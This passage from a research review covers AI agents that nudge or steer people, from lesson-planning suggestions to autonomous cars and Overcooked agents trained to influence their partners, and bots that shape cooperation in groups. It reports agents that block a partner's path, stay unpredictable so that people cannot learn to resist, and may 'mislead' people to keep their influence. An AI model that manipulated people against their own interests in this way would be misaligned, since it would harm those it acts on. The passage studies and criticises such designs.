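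Nofshin and colleagues tested the method only on simulated patients. When the patients behaved exactly as the model assumed, the agent learned faster than any alternative whom to help and how. One alternative needed hundreds of attempts to do better than chance. When the patients departed slightly from the model, their method outperformed the alternatives in 9 of 12 tests. When the burden of a session varied unpredictably, as it might with a patient's mood, even an agent that knew everything about the patient did worse.

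The model leaves out habituation, the tendency of repeated interventions to lose their effect, which has also been a problem in trials of personalised nudges. It also makes it hard to explain why the patient enrolled. Someone who always discounts at 0.8 would have seen a month earlier that the programme wasn't worth it to her, and would not have signed up. Hyperbolic discounting, in which people are most impatient about the immediate future, better describes a person who signs up and then balks on the first morning. Nofshin and colleagues leave hyperbolic discounting for later work.

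If she wanted to recover and then balked, the agent is helping her do something she chose. If she has always cared this little about the distant future, it is overriding a consistent preference that somebody else considers too short-sighted. Nofshin and colleagues say their method should be used only with people who already have the long-term goal, and that the agent must not change that goal.

### Nudges for teachers planning lessons

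In *From Practice to Nudge*, Liu, Sarkar and colleagues apply hybrid intelligence to a real workplace by adding nudges to an AI assistant that schoolteachers use to plan lessons. They listed teaching strategies that research supports, such as getting pupils to discuss their ideas or using examples from everyday life. A language model marked where these strategies appeared in records of teachers' conversations with the assistant, and experienced researchers corrected its work.

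From these records they built a network of which strategies tend to follow which in lessons with similar subjects, ages and pupils. Each teacher with a long enough history also gets a personal version that gives more weight to her own habits. As she plans, a language model identifies the strategy she is using, and the system combines the two networks to propose a next step, which she can ignore. For example, if she is planning an inquiry-based science lesson, it might suggest adding real-world applications and mention that other teachers in her position often do so.

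The design has to balance how easily a teacher can accept a suggestion against how much it might improve her lessons. Suggestions close to her habits change little, but unfamiliar ones are easier to dismiss. Liu and colleagues say they don't yet know how much weight to give each network.

The assistant was already in use when the paper appeared, but the nudges were not yet running in it. The evidence so far comes from past conversations that the researchers had not used to build the network. The system's recommendations closely matched what teachers went on to do and covered a broader range of strategies. The match shows that the system can predict what teachers will do, but a nudge toward what a teacher was about to do anyway has no effect. The broader suggestions could have an effect, but past conversations can't show whether teachers would have followed them or whether their lessons would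 have improved.

Liu and colleagues planned a trial that would randomly assign teachers to one of three groups. The first would receive nudges from the network, the second would receive suggestions from a language model alone, and the third would receive either generic nudges or none. The trial would measure whether teachers adopt the suggestions, how varied their methods become and what they think of the system. These measures would show whether the nudges change planning, but not whether pupils learn more.

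### How large an effect to expect

Estimates of how well nudges work in general differ widely. In a large meta-analysis, Mertens and colleagues concluded that nudges are effective across many areas of life. *Emotion Beyond Bias* gives the average effect in that meta-analysis as $d = 0.43$. This measure is nearly the same as Hedges' g, so the effect is small to medium.

Two replies in the same journal disputed that conclusion. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the data with a statistical correction for studies left unpublished because their results were disappointing, and found no remaining evidence that nudges work. In *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) saw no reason in the data to expect effects that are both large and reliable.

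Publication bias can greatly inflate the average reported effect when trials are small. Suppose 20% of people sign up for a savings plan without a nudge, and a trial has 100 people with the nudge and 100 without. The difference in sign-up rates must be at least about 11 percentage points to be statistically significant. If the true effect is 1 or 2 points, only trials that overestimate it many times over will have significant results. If journals publish mainly significant results, readers will mostly see those trials.

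This kind of correction depends on assumptions about which studies are missing. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) avoided the problem by obtaining all 126 trials run by two of the largest government "nudge units" in the United States, which covered 23 million people. They compared these with trials in academic journals.

| | Average increase in take-up | Relative to the group without the nudge |
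|---|---|---|
| Academic journals | 8.7 percentage points | 33.4% |
| Government nudge units | 1.4 percentage points | 8.0% |

DellaVigna and Linos estimate that selective publication, made worse by small trials, explains about 70% of the gap. Most of the rest comes from differences between the nudges.

The government figure is the safer starting point for a designer. It conflicts with the strongest reading of the reply by Maier and colleagues, because 1.4 percentage points is small but clearly above zero. If a letter that costs almost nothing goes to a million people, an effect of that size leads 14,000 more of them to take up a benefit, but when an agent works with one person, a typical nudge will hardly ever make a difference.

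In the first office example, the nudge raised the chance that the manager called for references by 30 percentage points, which made it almost as good as asking her. If the effect were only 1.4 points, the nudge would raise the expected reward from 5.8 to just 5.88. It would still be worth using if it had no drawbacks, but asking her would be far better, with an expected reward of 7.8. An agent that took its estimates from the published literature would rely on nudges too much.

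An average also combines very different studies. *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications* points out that they differ in their participants, designs and measures, and that some nudges may still be highly effective. According to *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge*, an earlier review of healthy-eating studies found that making healthy food easier to reach worked better than labelling it. The basket experiment suggests that information an agent selects for a particular person and decision might also work better than a standard letter. But the experiment's designer knew all the answers, and nobody has shown a similar gain in ordinary work. The effect of a nudge on a whole team would be even harder to predict, because its members also influence each other.

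### Nudges that work on AI agents

Language-model agents increasingly make choices for people, and they respond to nudges too. Cherep and colleagues gave the basket games to 14 models. People took the default basket 88% of the time, while GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and o3 Mini took it every time. Many models accepted random suggestions far more often than people did. The stronger reasoning models, such as GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, were close to people on most of these measures, but reasoning made them more expensive to run. Several models scored higher with the optimal nudge, although the researchers had designed it for people, but GPT-4o Mini scored between 130 and 138 whichever cells it saw.

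More reasoning doesn't protect a model from every nudge. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) tested 3,600 agents, running on six newer models, as shoppers in a simulated online grocery store. With more reasoning, the agents were less likely to accept a default but more likely to follow a nudge based on social influence.

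An agent that shops for the manager may therefore be swayed by a website's nudges when she wouldn't be. The differences also matter to anyone who tests nudges on simulated people before using them on real ones. A designer who tested a default on GPT-4o would have predicted that everyone would accept it, but about one person in eight turned it down.

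## How an agent steers a partner through its own moves, and why the effect fades

An agent that works alongside a person can change what she does through its own actions, without asking her for anything or rearranging her options. For example, when a car edges into the next lane, the driver behind usually brakes because that has become her best option. An agent that predicts such responses can choose actions that prompt the ones it wants. Researchers have built agents that do this in driving simulators and in the cooking game Overcooked. But when people met the same autonomous car dozens of times, they learned to anticipate it, and its influence faded.

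### Choosing a move for the reply it will get

Game theorists call this situation a leader-follower game, or Stackelberg game. The leader moves, and the follower picks the best reply to that move. A leader who can predict the replies picks the move whose reply suits it best:

$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a}\; R_A\big(s, a, h^{*}(a)\big), \qquad h^{*}(a) = \arg\max_{h}\; R_H(s, a, h)$$

Here $s$ is the situation, $a$ is the agent's sequence of moves and $h$ is the person's. $R_A$ scores outcomes for the agent and $R_H$ for the person. The agent has to work out the person's best reply to a sequence before it can score that sequence, so one optimisation is nested inside the other. Unlike the general planning formula, this one uses a single predicted reply instead of a range of possible ones, and it lets the agent and the person have different rewards.

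Suppose an autonomous car is stuck behind a lorry while a driver approaches in the next lane. The car can wait or merge in front of her.

| | She keeps her speed | She brakes |
|---|---|---|
| Car waits | Car 2, driver 10 | Car 2, driver 7 |
| Car merges | Car −100, driver −100 | Car 8, driver 7 |

The driver does best to keep her speed if the car waits and to brake if it merges. The car gets 2 in the first case and 8 in the second, so it merges. A car that treated her as an obstacle moving at a constant speed would predict that merging would cause a crash, so it would wait. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, argue that treating human drivers this way had made autonomous cars too defensive.

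The safety of the car's plan depends on how well it predicts whether she will brake. If there is a probability $p$ that she doesn't, merging is worth $8 - 108p$ on average, which is worse than waiting once $p$ exceeds about 5.6%. A more cautious car could edge over the line and pull back if she doesn't brake. Suppose that is worth 7 if she brakes and 1 if she doesn't. Edging over is then the best of the three options when $p$ is between about 1% and 83%.

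To predict how a real driver will respond, the car needs an estimate of what she cares about. Sadigh's *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* models the driver's reward as a weighted sum of features such as her speed and her distance from other cars and the lane's edges. The researchers learn the weights from people driving in a simulator. The car then searches for the steering and acceleration that will give it the best result once the driver has responded.

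This search produced tactics that nobody had programmed. In work by Sadigh and colleagues, the car merged in front of a driver to slow her down, blocked two lanes to move her into a third, and backed up slightly at an intersection so that she would go first. When ten licensed drivers tried the simulator, they reacted on average as the car had planned, although their driving didn't match its predictions exactly.

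A planner that looks further ahead can find more of these opportunities. *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) compared a short-range planner with versions that added a longer-range strategy. When the autonomous car started ahead of the human driver, the longer-range versions merged faster than the short-range planner. When it started behind, all the planners overtook her, but only the longer-range versions then merged into her lane. The short-range planner also didn't account for how small changes in its own steering would alter her response, so its short horizon may not be the only reason it did worse.

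### Learning to influence from recordings of other people

The leader-follower method assumes that people choose something close to their best reply. In a cooperative task, a person who always did that would hardly need steering. Influence is most useful when a person is making a mistake or lacks information, and in those cases the agent has to know how people actually behave.

In *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Dragan and Levine (2023) used recordings of people playing Overcooked with each other to try to train an agent to steer its partner. They used offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns only from a fixed set of recordings and not by trial and error. An agent that imitates the recordings will play about as well as the people in them. Offline reinforcement learning can do better because it scores each action separately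 and can then combine actions from different games.

The score of an action $a$ in situation $s$ is the reward it earns immediately plus the discounted value of the situation it leads to:

$$Q(s, a) = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

Here $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the next situation, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Value therefore spreads backwards from a delivery to the actions that made it possible, even if those actions come from another recording.

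For example, suppose a soup earns 40 points if the agent's partner delivers it and 20 if the agent does. In one recording, a player puts a plate on the counter by mistake and no one uses it. In another, a player notices a plate within reach, fills it and delivers the soup. Both recordings include the same situation, a plate lying near a player. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, that situation is worth 36, because in the second recording the delivery comes one step after the player fills the plate. Putting the plate down is then worth 0.9 × 36, or 32.4. Filling the plate and delivering the soup itself would earn the agent only 0.9 × 20, or 18. It therefore learns to leave the plate near its partner, although no recording shows anyone doing this successfully.

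The calculation depends on how often people take the plate. If they took it only half the time and the agent gained nothing the rest of the time, putting it down would be worth 16.2, so the agent should deliver the soup itself.

Offline learning has a weakness, which is that the agent can greatly overestimate an action that hardly appears in the recordings, and it has no chance to find out that it is wrong. Hong and colleagues used a method called conservative Q-learning, which adds a penalty during training:

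$$\alpha\left(\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\log \sum_{a} e^{Q(s,a)}\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{s,a}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\right)$$

The first term is close to the highest score of any possible action, and the second is the average score of the actions people took. The penalty grows when an action people didn't take scores much higher than the ones they took. This lets the agent combine familiar steps in new ways but discourages it from relying on steps it has never seen.

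### Placing plates and blocking onions

The first experiment used recordings of 25 games of 1,200 time steps each. In 20 of them, both people played normally. In the other five, one player also earned a small reward for moving ingredients to the counters, and the partner didn't know this. The researchers then changed the scoring. In one kitchen, a soup earned double if the human partner delivered it. In another, it earned double if it contained only tomatoes. They recalculated the rewards in the recordings under the new rules and trained the agent on the result.

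Ten people tested the agents, playing 30 games of 400 steps in each kitchen with each kind of agent. They didn't know about the bonuses. According to Science News' *AI learned how to sway humans by watching a cooperative cooking game*, teams with the offline agent averaged 220 points in the kitchen with the delivery bonus, about 50% more than teams with the best alternative, and 165 in the kitchen with the tomato bonus, about double. The alternatives were an agent that imitated all the recordings, one that imitated only the ten best games, and one trained with simulated partners by fictitious co-play.

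In one game illustrated by Hong and colleagues, the agent put a plate on the counter near its partner and left to fetch ingredients. The partner dropped an onion, took the plate and served the soup. Nobody had passed a plate this way in the recordings. But an illustrated game and a higher score don't show how often the agent changed what people did. Teams also earned more in the last 100 steps than in the first 100, which the researchers take as a sign that coordination improved. Some of that rise was inevitable, because every game starts with empty pots. Stefanos Nikolaidis, a robotics researcher who wasn't involved, told Science News that he wished the paper had better documented how the method changed people's behaviour.

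In another experiment, the agent was designed to influence its partner's latent strategy. It estimated that strategy from its last few observations and chose its own actions partly on that basis. It trained on 20 new games per kitchen, in which one player knew about a tomato bonus and the other knew only that some information was missing. When a partner headed for the onions, the trained agent stood in the way. Once the partner appeared to be going for the tomatoes, the agent went back to its own work. Estimating the partner's strategy raised scores by roughly 50% on average compared with the simpler offline agent.

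The researchers also paired the agents with a program that always fetched onions, whatever its partner did. All the agents then scored about the same, so the new agent wasn't simply a better cook. But the test doesn't separate influence from adaptation, because an agent that adjusted well to people without changing them would also have lost its advantage with a partner that never varied.

Blocking someone's way is a cruder kind of influence than leaving a plate within reach. The partner can ignore the plate, but she can't get past the agent to reach the onions. Micah Carroll, who led the earlier Overcooked work on imitating people, told Science News that blocking could be seen as coercion. The partner also can't tell the agent that she would rather be persuaded to use tomatoes than be kept from the onions.

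These games lasted 400 steps, so they couldn't show whether the tactics would still work on someone who had seen them many times.

### How drivers learned to get past the car

Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, tested this with a car that used the leader-follower method. Each participant encountered the car 36 times, 12 times each on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. The 45 online participants watched an animation of the start of each encounter and chose whether to yield or pass. Another 10 people drove in person with a steering wheel and pedals.

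The car's reward at each moment was

$$r_{\text{car}} = -v - 10 \cdot [\text{collision}]$$

where $v$ is the speed of the person's car and the bracket equals 1 if there is a collision and 0 otherwise. The car therefore gained by slowing people down. The participants saw a score that rose with their own progress and fell if they crashed or left the road.

At first, the car often influenced people as intended. By the last encounter, online participants passed it significantly more often than in the first (p < 0.001), and in-person drivers covered significantly more ground. Online participants had learned to ignore the car's manoeuvres, and in-person drivers had learned to anticipate and avoid them. The exception was the roundabout, where online participants had rarely yielded even at first, perhaps because they thought they had the right of way.

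The in-person drivers had practised without the autonomous car until they reached expert scores, so the change in their driving wasn't just from learning the controls. But nobody drove the same trials next to a car with an ordinary goal, so practice at driving near another car may explain part of it.

The car failed because its model of the driver was fixed. It treated every encounter as a new game and predicted the same reply to the same move every time. In the example with the lorry, the car gets 8 by merging because the driver reacts to a move it has already made. A driver who expects the merge can accelerate early and close the gap. She then becomes, in effect, the leader, and the car's best reply is to wait, which gives her 10 instead of 7. A car whose model doesn't allow for this keeps merging, and even a 10% chance that she won't brake lowers the value of merging from 8 to −2.8.

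### Keeping people guessing

Sagheb, Mun and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, first reported these results and proposed making the robot harder to predict. A designer could add random noise to its movements or reward it for taking different paths each time. The version that did best in simulations rewards the robot for keeping people unsure of its goals:

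$$R = \sum_{t} r_t + \lambda\, H(b_{\text{next}})$$

Here $b_{\text{next}}$ is what the person will believe at the next encounter about how the robot coordinates with her, such as whether it cares about avoiding a collision. The entropy $H$ measures her uncertainty. It is 0.47 bits if she is 90% sure that the robot will give way, and 1 bit if she thinks the chances are even. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the robot will give up to keep her uncertain.

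The researchers tested this version with a drone and 11 people. Each person walked back and forth across a room to collect blocks while the drone flew across their path. An ordinary leader-follower drone always backed off when someone came within a certain distance. The unpredictable drone switched at random between backing off early and holding its course until the person was very close. In 25 crossings with each drone, the unpredictable one spent significantly less time backing away.

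The study gives weaker evidence that the effect fades. The ordinary drone backed away for longer in its last eight crossings than in its first eight, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.09). People may also have kept yielding to the unpredictable drone because it is sensible to be careful near a flying machine that might not stop.

### Modelling how a person's reactions change

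The 2025 framework doesn't reward unpredictability directly. Instead, it gives the robot a model of how a person's reactions change:

$$h_t = \pi_H(s_t, z_t)$$

$$z_{t+1} = g_s(s_t, a_t, h_t, z_t, \phi_t)$$

$$\phi_{t+1} = g_l(s_t, a_t, h_t, \phi_t)$$

In the first equation, the person's action $h_t$ depends on the situation $s_t$ and her current strategy $z_t$, such as driving defensively. In the next equation, her strategy changes in response to the robot's action $a_t$, according to her current rules for reacting, $\phi_t$. At first her rule might be to slow down when the car merges. In the last equation, the rules can also change, so after enough merges she might speed up instead.

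The robot can see the road, but it has to infer $z$ and $\phi$ from her behaviour, much as an agent in Overcooked infers whether its partner is cooking or serving. It then looks for the actions that will earn the most reward over the whole series of encounters, accounting for how each action might change her. This problem is called a mixed-observability Markov decision process, because the robot can observe only part of the situation. The ordinary leader-follower method is a special case with no $\phi$, and many methods that infer a latent strategy are special cases in which $\phi$ never changes.

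In one of the researchers' simulations, an artificial driver yielded to the car at first, but took the initiative once the car had merged in front of it in more than three of the last six encounters. With the payoffs from the lorry example, a car with a fixed model would merge four times for 8 points each, then merge again and crash. A car that knew the rule could merge four times, wait the three times needed for the driver to yield again, and repeat. The car would average 5.4 points per encounter and the driver 8.3, compared with 2 and 10 if the car always waited.

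The real planner had to infer how the driver was behaving. Over 100 encounters with each simulated driver, it slowed the driver more than the leader-follower car did and had fewer collisions. Its designers had set it up to consider both roles the simulated driver could take, an advantage it might lack on a real road.

Finding the exact best plan takes too much computation in most realistic settings, so designers have to simplify. Sagheb and colleagues show that the unpredictable drone uses one such simplification, predicting what the person will learn only one step ahead. The 11-person study in the 2025 paper is the same drone study, so it doesn't add new evidence.

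In the new test, 20 people drove in the simulator. Each completed 30 highway trials and 30 intersection trials with each of three cars: the leader-follower car, the same car with random noise added to its actions, and one that used a close approximation of the full framework.

- People made less progress with the new car than with either of the others, in both settings (p < 0.001).
- At the intersection, the new car also had fewer collisions than the others. On the highway, it had about as many as the noisy car.
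- Participants found the new car harder to predict than the other two and felt that they changed their own driving more because of it.

All three cars influenced people at first. Participants then found ways to avoid the influence of the leader-follower car and the noisy one, but the new car was still slowing them or crossing ahead of them in the late trials. The reported statistical tests compare the cars' average results, so they are better evidence of the new car's greater overall influence than of its lasting influence. Thirty encounters in each setting is also few compared with years of commuting.

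The noisy car's failure suggests that randomness alone isn't enough. The new car was harder to predict even though its reward didn't favour unpredictability, probably because it changed its behaviour as people changed theirs. This makes it hard to learn a lasting way around it.

### When fading influence protects people

Whether it is good for a robot to keep its influence depends on how it uses that influence. The papers describe the car's aim as keeping drivers to a safe speed, but its reward included no safe speed. The reward kept rising as people drove slower, and would have been highest if they had driven backwards. The participants earned points for moving forward, so apart from avoiding a crash, they and the car had opposite goals. Drivers who learned to get past the car were protecting their own interests, not failing to cooperate, and the researchers' remedy made it harder for them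 to do so.

The framework's definition of influence permits this. Sagheb and colleagues call a robot's behaviour influential if it makes the person act differently and earns the robot a higher reward than before. The person doesn't have to benefit. The 2022 paper also notes that robots normally reveal their intentions but may "mislead" people to keep their influence.

Being hard to predict isn't always an advantage for the robot. *When Should a Leader Act Suboptimally?* (Karabag, Smith and colleagues, 2023) studies repeated leader-follower games in which the follower has to learn the leader's habits by watching. In its example, a car meets a pedestrian who is about to cross the road.

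| | Pedestrian waits | Pedestrian crosses at once |
|---|---|---|
| Car stops | Car 0, pedestrian 2 | Car 0, pedestrian 1 |
| Car proceeds | Car 2, pedestrian 0 | Car −8, pedestrian 1 |

The pedestrian does best to wait if the car stops more than half the time. If he knew exactly how often the car stops, it could stop just over half the time and average about 1, because he would still wait. But suppose he has seen the car only once. About half the time it will have stopped, so he waits and the car averages 1. Otherwise it will have driven on, so he crosses at once and the car averages −4. Its overall average in the second encounter is −1.5. A car that always stopped would get 0, because he would understand it after one encounter.

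The loss shrinks as the pedestrian sees more of the car, but it can shrink slowly. Halving the paper's bound on the loss takes about four times as many encounters. Karabag and colleagues also ran a driving study with people. Less random strategies earned the car more in that study, even though they would have done worse against someone who knew the car's habits perfectly.

The two lines of work are compatible. The car benefited from being predictable because it did badly when the pedestrian misjudged it, while the drone benefited from being unpredictable because people who could tell when it would back off insisted on going first. If an agent does better when its partner can't foresee its moves, that is a warning sign that she would resist them if she saw them coming. It isn't proof, since an agent may also need to surprise someone who is about to make a mistake.

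The same check applies to the purchasing manager, whose agent finishes everything except the reference calls so that she will make them. If she wants good orders, she loses nothing by noticing the pattern, and she may start calling earlier. But if the calls mainly help somebody else, she has reason to start ignoring the agent's tactic.

This suggests influence should last longer when it serves a goal the person shares, but these experiments don't test that. The driving studies lasted long enough for people to adapt, but the goals conflicted. The cooking games had a shared score, but they were short, and the players didn't know about the bonus the agent was pursuing. A useful experiment would have people work with the same robot for many sessions, with one group sharing the robot's goal and the other having a conflicting goal.

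A model of how people change could also make a robot more careful. Sagheb and colleagues warn that cars that repeatedly cut in may make drivers more aggressive. A robot with such a model could foresee this, but it would stop cutting in only if its reward counted the harm. Otherwise, it could use the same model to find out how far it can push people. The variable $z$ can also stand for a person's preferences, and training may reward an agent for changing them.

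So far, the experiments have involved one robot and one person at a time. Each additional person adds a $z$ and a $\phi$ for the robot to estimate, and the calculation quickly becomes infeasible. Sagheb and colleagues say it isn't yet clear which simplifications would work for a group.

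## How a few agents can change cooperation in a group

Most research on influencing groups uses much simpler agents that don't try to model each person. These agents, usually called bots, follow a fixed rule and respond only to the people near them. A few bots can help people coordinate, but it is harder for them to get people to pay for something everyone shares.

### Coordination and social dilemmas

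In a coordination problem, everyone gains if their choices fit together. Suppose two purchasing managers share supplier records, and each can use an old program or a new one.

| | Second manager uses the old one | Second manager uses the new one |
|---|---|---|
| First manager uses the old one | 2 each | 0 each |
| First manager uses the new one | 0 each | 3 each |

If both use the old program, neither gains by switching alone. They want the same thing and can still get stuck.

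In a social dilemma, each person gains by leaving the effort to others. Suppose five managers can each spend an hour phoning for references and share their notes. Each hour of calls saves the group three hours, or 0.6 hours per manager. If all five make calls, each saves 3 hours and spends 1, for a gain of 2. If one manager skips her calls and the other four make theirs, she gains 2.4. Skipping leaves her 0.4 hours better off however many of the others call, but if all five skip, they gain nothing. Economists call this a public goods game.

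### Random moves in a colouring puzzle

Shirado and Christakis (2017), in *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, gave 230 online groups a coordination problem. Each group formed a network of 20 positions, and each player could choose green, orange or purple at any time. The group had five minutes to find a colouring in which no two neighbours had the same colour. The 4,000 participants saw only their own colour and their neighbours' colours. Everyone in a group earned more if the group finished sooner, so nobody gained by delaying.

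In most groups, three bots replaced three people. Every 1.5 seconds, each bot chose the colour least common among its neighbours. Some bots instead chose a colour at random 10% or 30% of the time.

Random choices can help because a group may get stuck when everyone plays sensibly. A smaller puzzle with four players in a row and two colours shows how.

| | A | B | C | D | Clashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
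| Stuck | red | blue | blue | red | 1 |
| D switches at random | red | blue | blue | blue | 2 |
| C responds | red | blue | red | blue | 0 |

At first B clashes with C, but if either switched, they would clash with their other neighbour instead. D's switch makes things worse for a moment, and that gives C a reason to change.

The next table shows the share of groups that solved the real puzzle, as reported in the study's supplement, *Locally Noisy Autonomous Agents Improve Global Human Coordination in Network Experiments SI*. Groups without bots solved it 67% of the time.

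| Bots' random choices | Bots with the most neighbours | Bots in random positions | Bots with the fewest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 45% | 50% |
| 10% | 85% | 55% | 65% |
| 30% | 50% | 50% | 70% |

Well-connected bots with 10% randomness also cut the median time from 232 seconds to 103 (p = 0.015). No other combination was significantly better than people alone, and seven of the nine had a lower success rate. With 20 groups per combination and nine comparisons, luck may have contributed to the best result. But groups without bots also did best when their best-connected members occasionally made a choice that looked wrong.

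The amount of randomness matters because neighbours need time to respond. Together, three bots make a random change of colour about every 7.5 seconds at 10% randomness and about every 2.5 seconds at 30%. Well-connected bots with no randomness made people around them experiment less and stay stuck for longer, while bots at 30% made the whole network erratic. At 10%, well-connected people experimented more and people at the edges experimented less. Even clashes between people with no bot as a neighbour were resolved sooner.

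These bots worked about as well as fixing three positions in colours from a known solution, which requires knowing the whole network. But people were less satisfied with noisier neighbours and preferred the bots that never acted randomly. When the researchers labelled the bots in a further test with 340 people, groups took about 153 seconds instead of 103. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but 20 groups are too few to rule out a real slowdown.

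### Why generous agents don't make others generous

Nobody in the colouring puzzle could profit from someone else's effort by holding back their own. In a public goods game they can. Hintze and Adami (2024), in *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents*, simulated such games at Michigan State University. If a player has $k$ neighbours and the group multiplies every contribution by $r$, contributing 1 instead of nothing changes her own payoff by

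$$\frac{r}{k+1} - 1$$

In the managers' example, $r$ is 3 and $k$ is 4, so the loss is 0.4. The number of other contributors doesn't appear in the formula, so adding agents that always contribute makes everyone richer but doesn't change the temptation not to contribute.

The simulation had 1,024 players, each with some probability of contributing. Players who earned more left more copies of themselves in the next generation, for 10,000 generations. Agents then replaced some of each player's neighbours under one of three rules:

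- When agents always contributed, players contributed no more than before. Total contributions rose only because of the agents' own.
- When players controlled the agents around them, they evolved to make the agents contribute while keeping their own money.
- When agents copied the player, players began to contribute at much lower values of $r$.

Copying works because a contribution then brings others with it. If a share $\rho$ of her neighbours are copying agents, contributing pays when

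$$r \geq \frac{k+1}{\rho k + 1}$$

In a group of five, $r$ has to be at least 5 with no copying agents, but only 2.5 if one neighbour in four is a copying agent. In the example, if a manager spent an hour on calls, the agent would do the same, and she would receive 1.2 hours of benefit for her hour.

The simulated agents copy a player's move without error in the same round, which requires knowing the move in advance. A real agent could usually respond only after the player has moved. The best-known rule for doing this is tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then repeats the partner's last move.

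### Changing who deals with whom

*Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (Shirado and Christakis, 2020) tested bots in a cooperation game that groups of 16 people played for 30 rounds. In each round, a player could pay 5 cents per neighbour to give every neighbour 10 cents, or give nothing. Without bots, the share of people who cooperated fell from 65% to 36%. Giving each person one bot as a neighbour made little difference to this decline, whether the bots played tit-for-tat or always cooperated.

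Other bots always cooperated too, but they also offered people chances to change their neighbours.

| What the bots offered | People cooperating at the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| A chance to make or break a tie, chosen at random | 67% | 68% |
| A new tie to someone who had cooperated | 70% | 32% |
| A chance to drop a neighbour who hadn't cooperated | 60% | 79% |

People cooperated more when a larger share of their neighbours did. Cutting ties with non-cooperators raised that share and let cooperators cluster together, where they eventually earned more than the others. Introducing everyone to cooperators let non-cooperators connect to them, and the cooperators then stopped cooperating.

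Each condition had only eight groups, but the gap between the last two rows is very large. In a second experiment, a single bot with five ties also raised cooperation. It cut ties with neighbours who didn't cooperate and advised its other neighbours to drop non-cooperators too. Once those neighbours had no non-cooperators left to drop, the bot introduced them to more cooperators. This method is a form of ostracism, and we can learn little from the average about how the people who were dropped fared.

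### How many bots, and how strongly they should respond

Fu, Chen and Christakis (2026), in *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems*, published in PNAS, worked out how many bots a network needs. In their model, people sit in a network and tend to copy neighbours who earn more. A cooperator pays $c$ to give a neighbour $b$. If everyone has $k$ neighbours, and cooperation would lose out without bots, the share of positions that bots must fill before cooperation becomes the commoner behaviour simplifies to

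$$p^{*} = \frac{kc - b}{(k-1)(\Delta + c)}$$

Here $\Delta$ is how much more a cooperator earns from meeting a bot than a defector does, so it measures how strongly the bots respond to what people do. The table uses four neighbours, a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3.5, as in the paper's main example.

| What the bot does | $\Delta$ | Share of bots needed |
|---|---|---|
| Helps cooperators and refuses defectors, like tit-for-tat | 2.5 | 5% |
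| Nothing | 0 | 17% |
| Helps everyone | −1 | No share is enough |

The last row follows from Fu and colleagues' formula, though they don't discuss this case. A bot that helps everyone gives cooperators and defectors the same 3.5, but only the cooperators lose payoff by helping it back. Even a bot that does nothing is better, because it takes up a place where a defector could have exploited a cooperator.

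Adding bots raises cooperation only up to a point, which in the example is when they fill between 40% and 50% of the positions. Beyond that, additional bots break up clusters of cooperators and leave people with too few human neighbours to copy. The formula gives 42% cooperation without bots, about 56% with the best number of inactive bots, and about 78% with the best number that respond like tit-for-tat. How the bots respond therefore matters more than how many there are. A few responsive bots can shift a group toward cooperation, but getting the most cooperation would take nearly as many bots as people.

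The formula may also explain why tit-for-tat failed in the live game. With five neighbours and a benefit twice the cost, the formula requires bots in 37.5% of the positions, but bots made up only about 18% of each person's neighbours. This comparison is rough because the people in the experiment could change neighbours and may not copy success the way simulated players do. Fu and colleagues tested their results only in simulations.

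### Agents that help a group reach a target

In some dilemmas the group's contributions must reach a certain total, and anything beyond that is wasted. Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2021) studied a game of this kind in *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas*. Each of six players starts with 40 units and can pay in 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the group collects 120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it doesn't, there is a 90% chance that they all lose it. A player who pays her fair share of 20 keeps 20 if the group succeeds. One who pays nothing keeps 40 if the others still reach 120, but only 4 on average if they don't.

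Eight of 12 all-human groups reached the target. When people chose an agent to play for them, 13 of 15 groups did, and when they set the agent's rules themselves, seven of eight did. The researchers then formed mixed groups of three people and three agents taken from the successful agent groups, expecting the agents to nudge people into contributing. Judging by the numbers in the follow-up survey, 11 of the 16 mixed groups succeeded, about the same rate as all-human groups. With so few groups, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

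People also misjudged how much the agents contributed. They knew that some members were agents but not which ones. In groups that failed, 80% of the people thought the humans had contributed more, but the agents had contributed very slightly more. In groups that succeeded, 48% thought so, although the agents had contributed about 8% more.

Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2022) found in *The art of compensation* that people in the mixed groups earned more on average than people in all-human groups, which suggests they were relying on the agents. Their model shows why this would make sense. Each player has, say, 100 units and can contribute 10, and the group of six needs three contributors to avoid a 90% risk of losing everything.

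| Others who contribute | Expected payoff if she contributes | If she doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than two | 0 | 10 |
| Exactly two | 90 | 10 |
| Three or more | 90 | 100 |

A player gains from contributing only if her contribution is the one that brings the group to the target. With three agents that always contribute, no player's contribution can do that, so the simulated players stop contributing. If the agents never contribute, the players have to reach the target by themselves, and when the risk is high they contribute more than they would without agents.

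Generous agents can encourage people to contribute or replace their effort, depending on how much the agents leave for them to do. When a group of six needs five contributors, people alone often fall short, and their contributions are wasted. If three of the six are agents that reliably contribute, only two of the three people need to, so the target is within reach and a larger share of the people contribute.

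### Prompts for online teams

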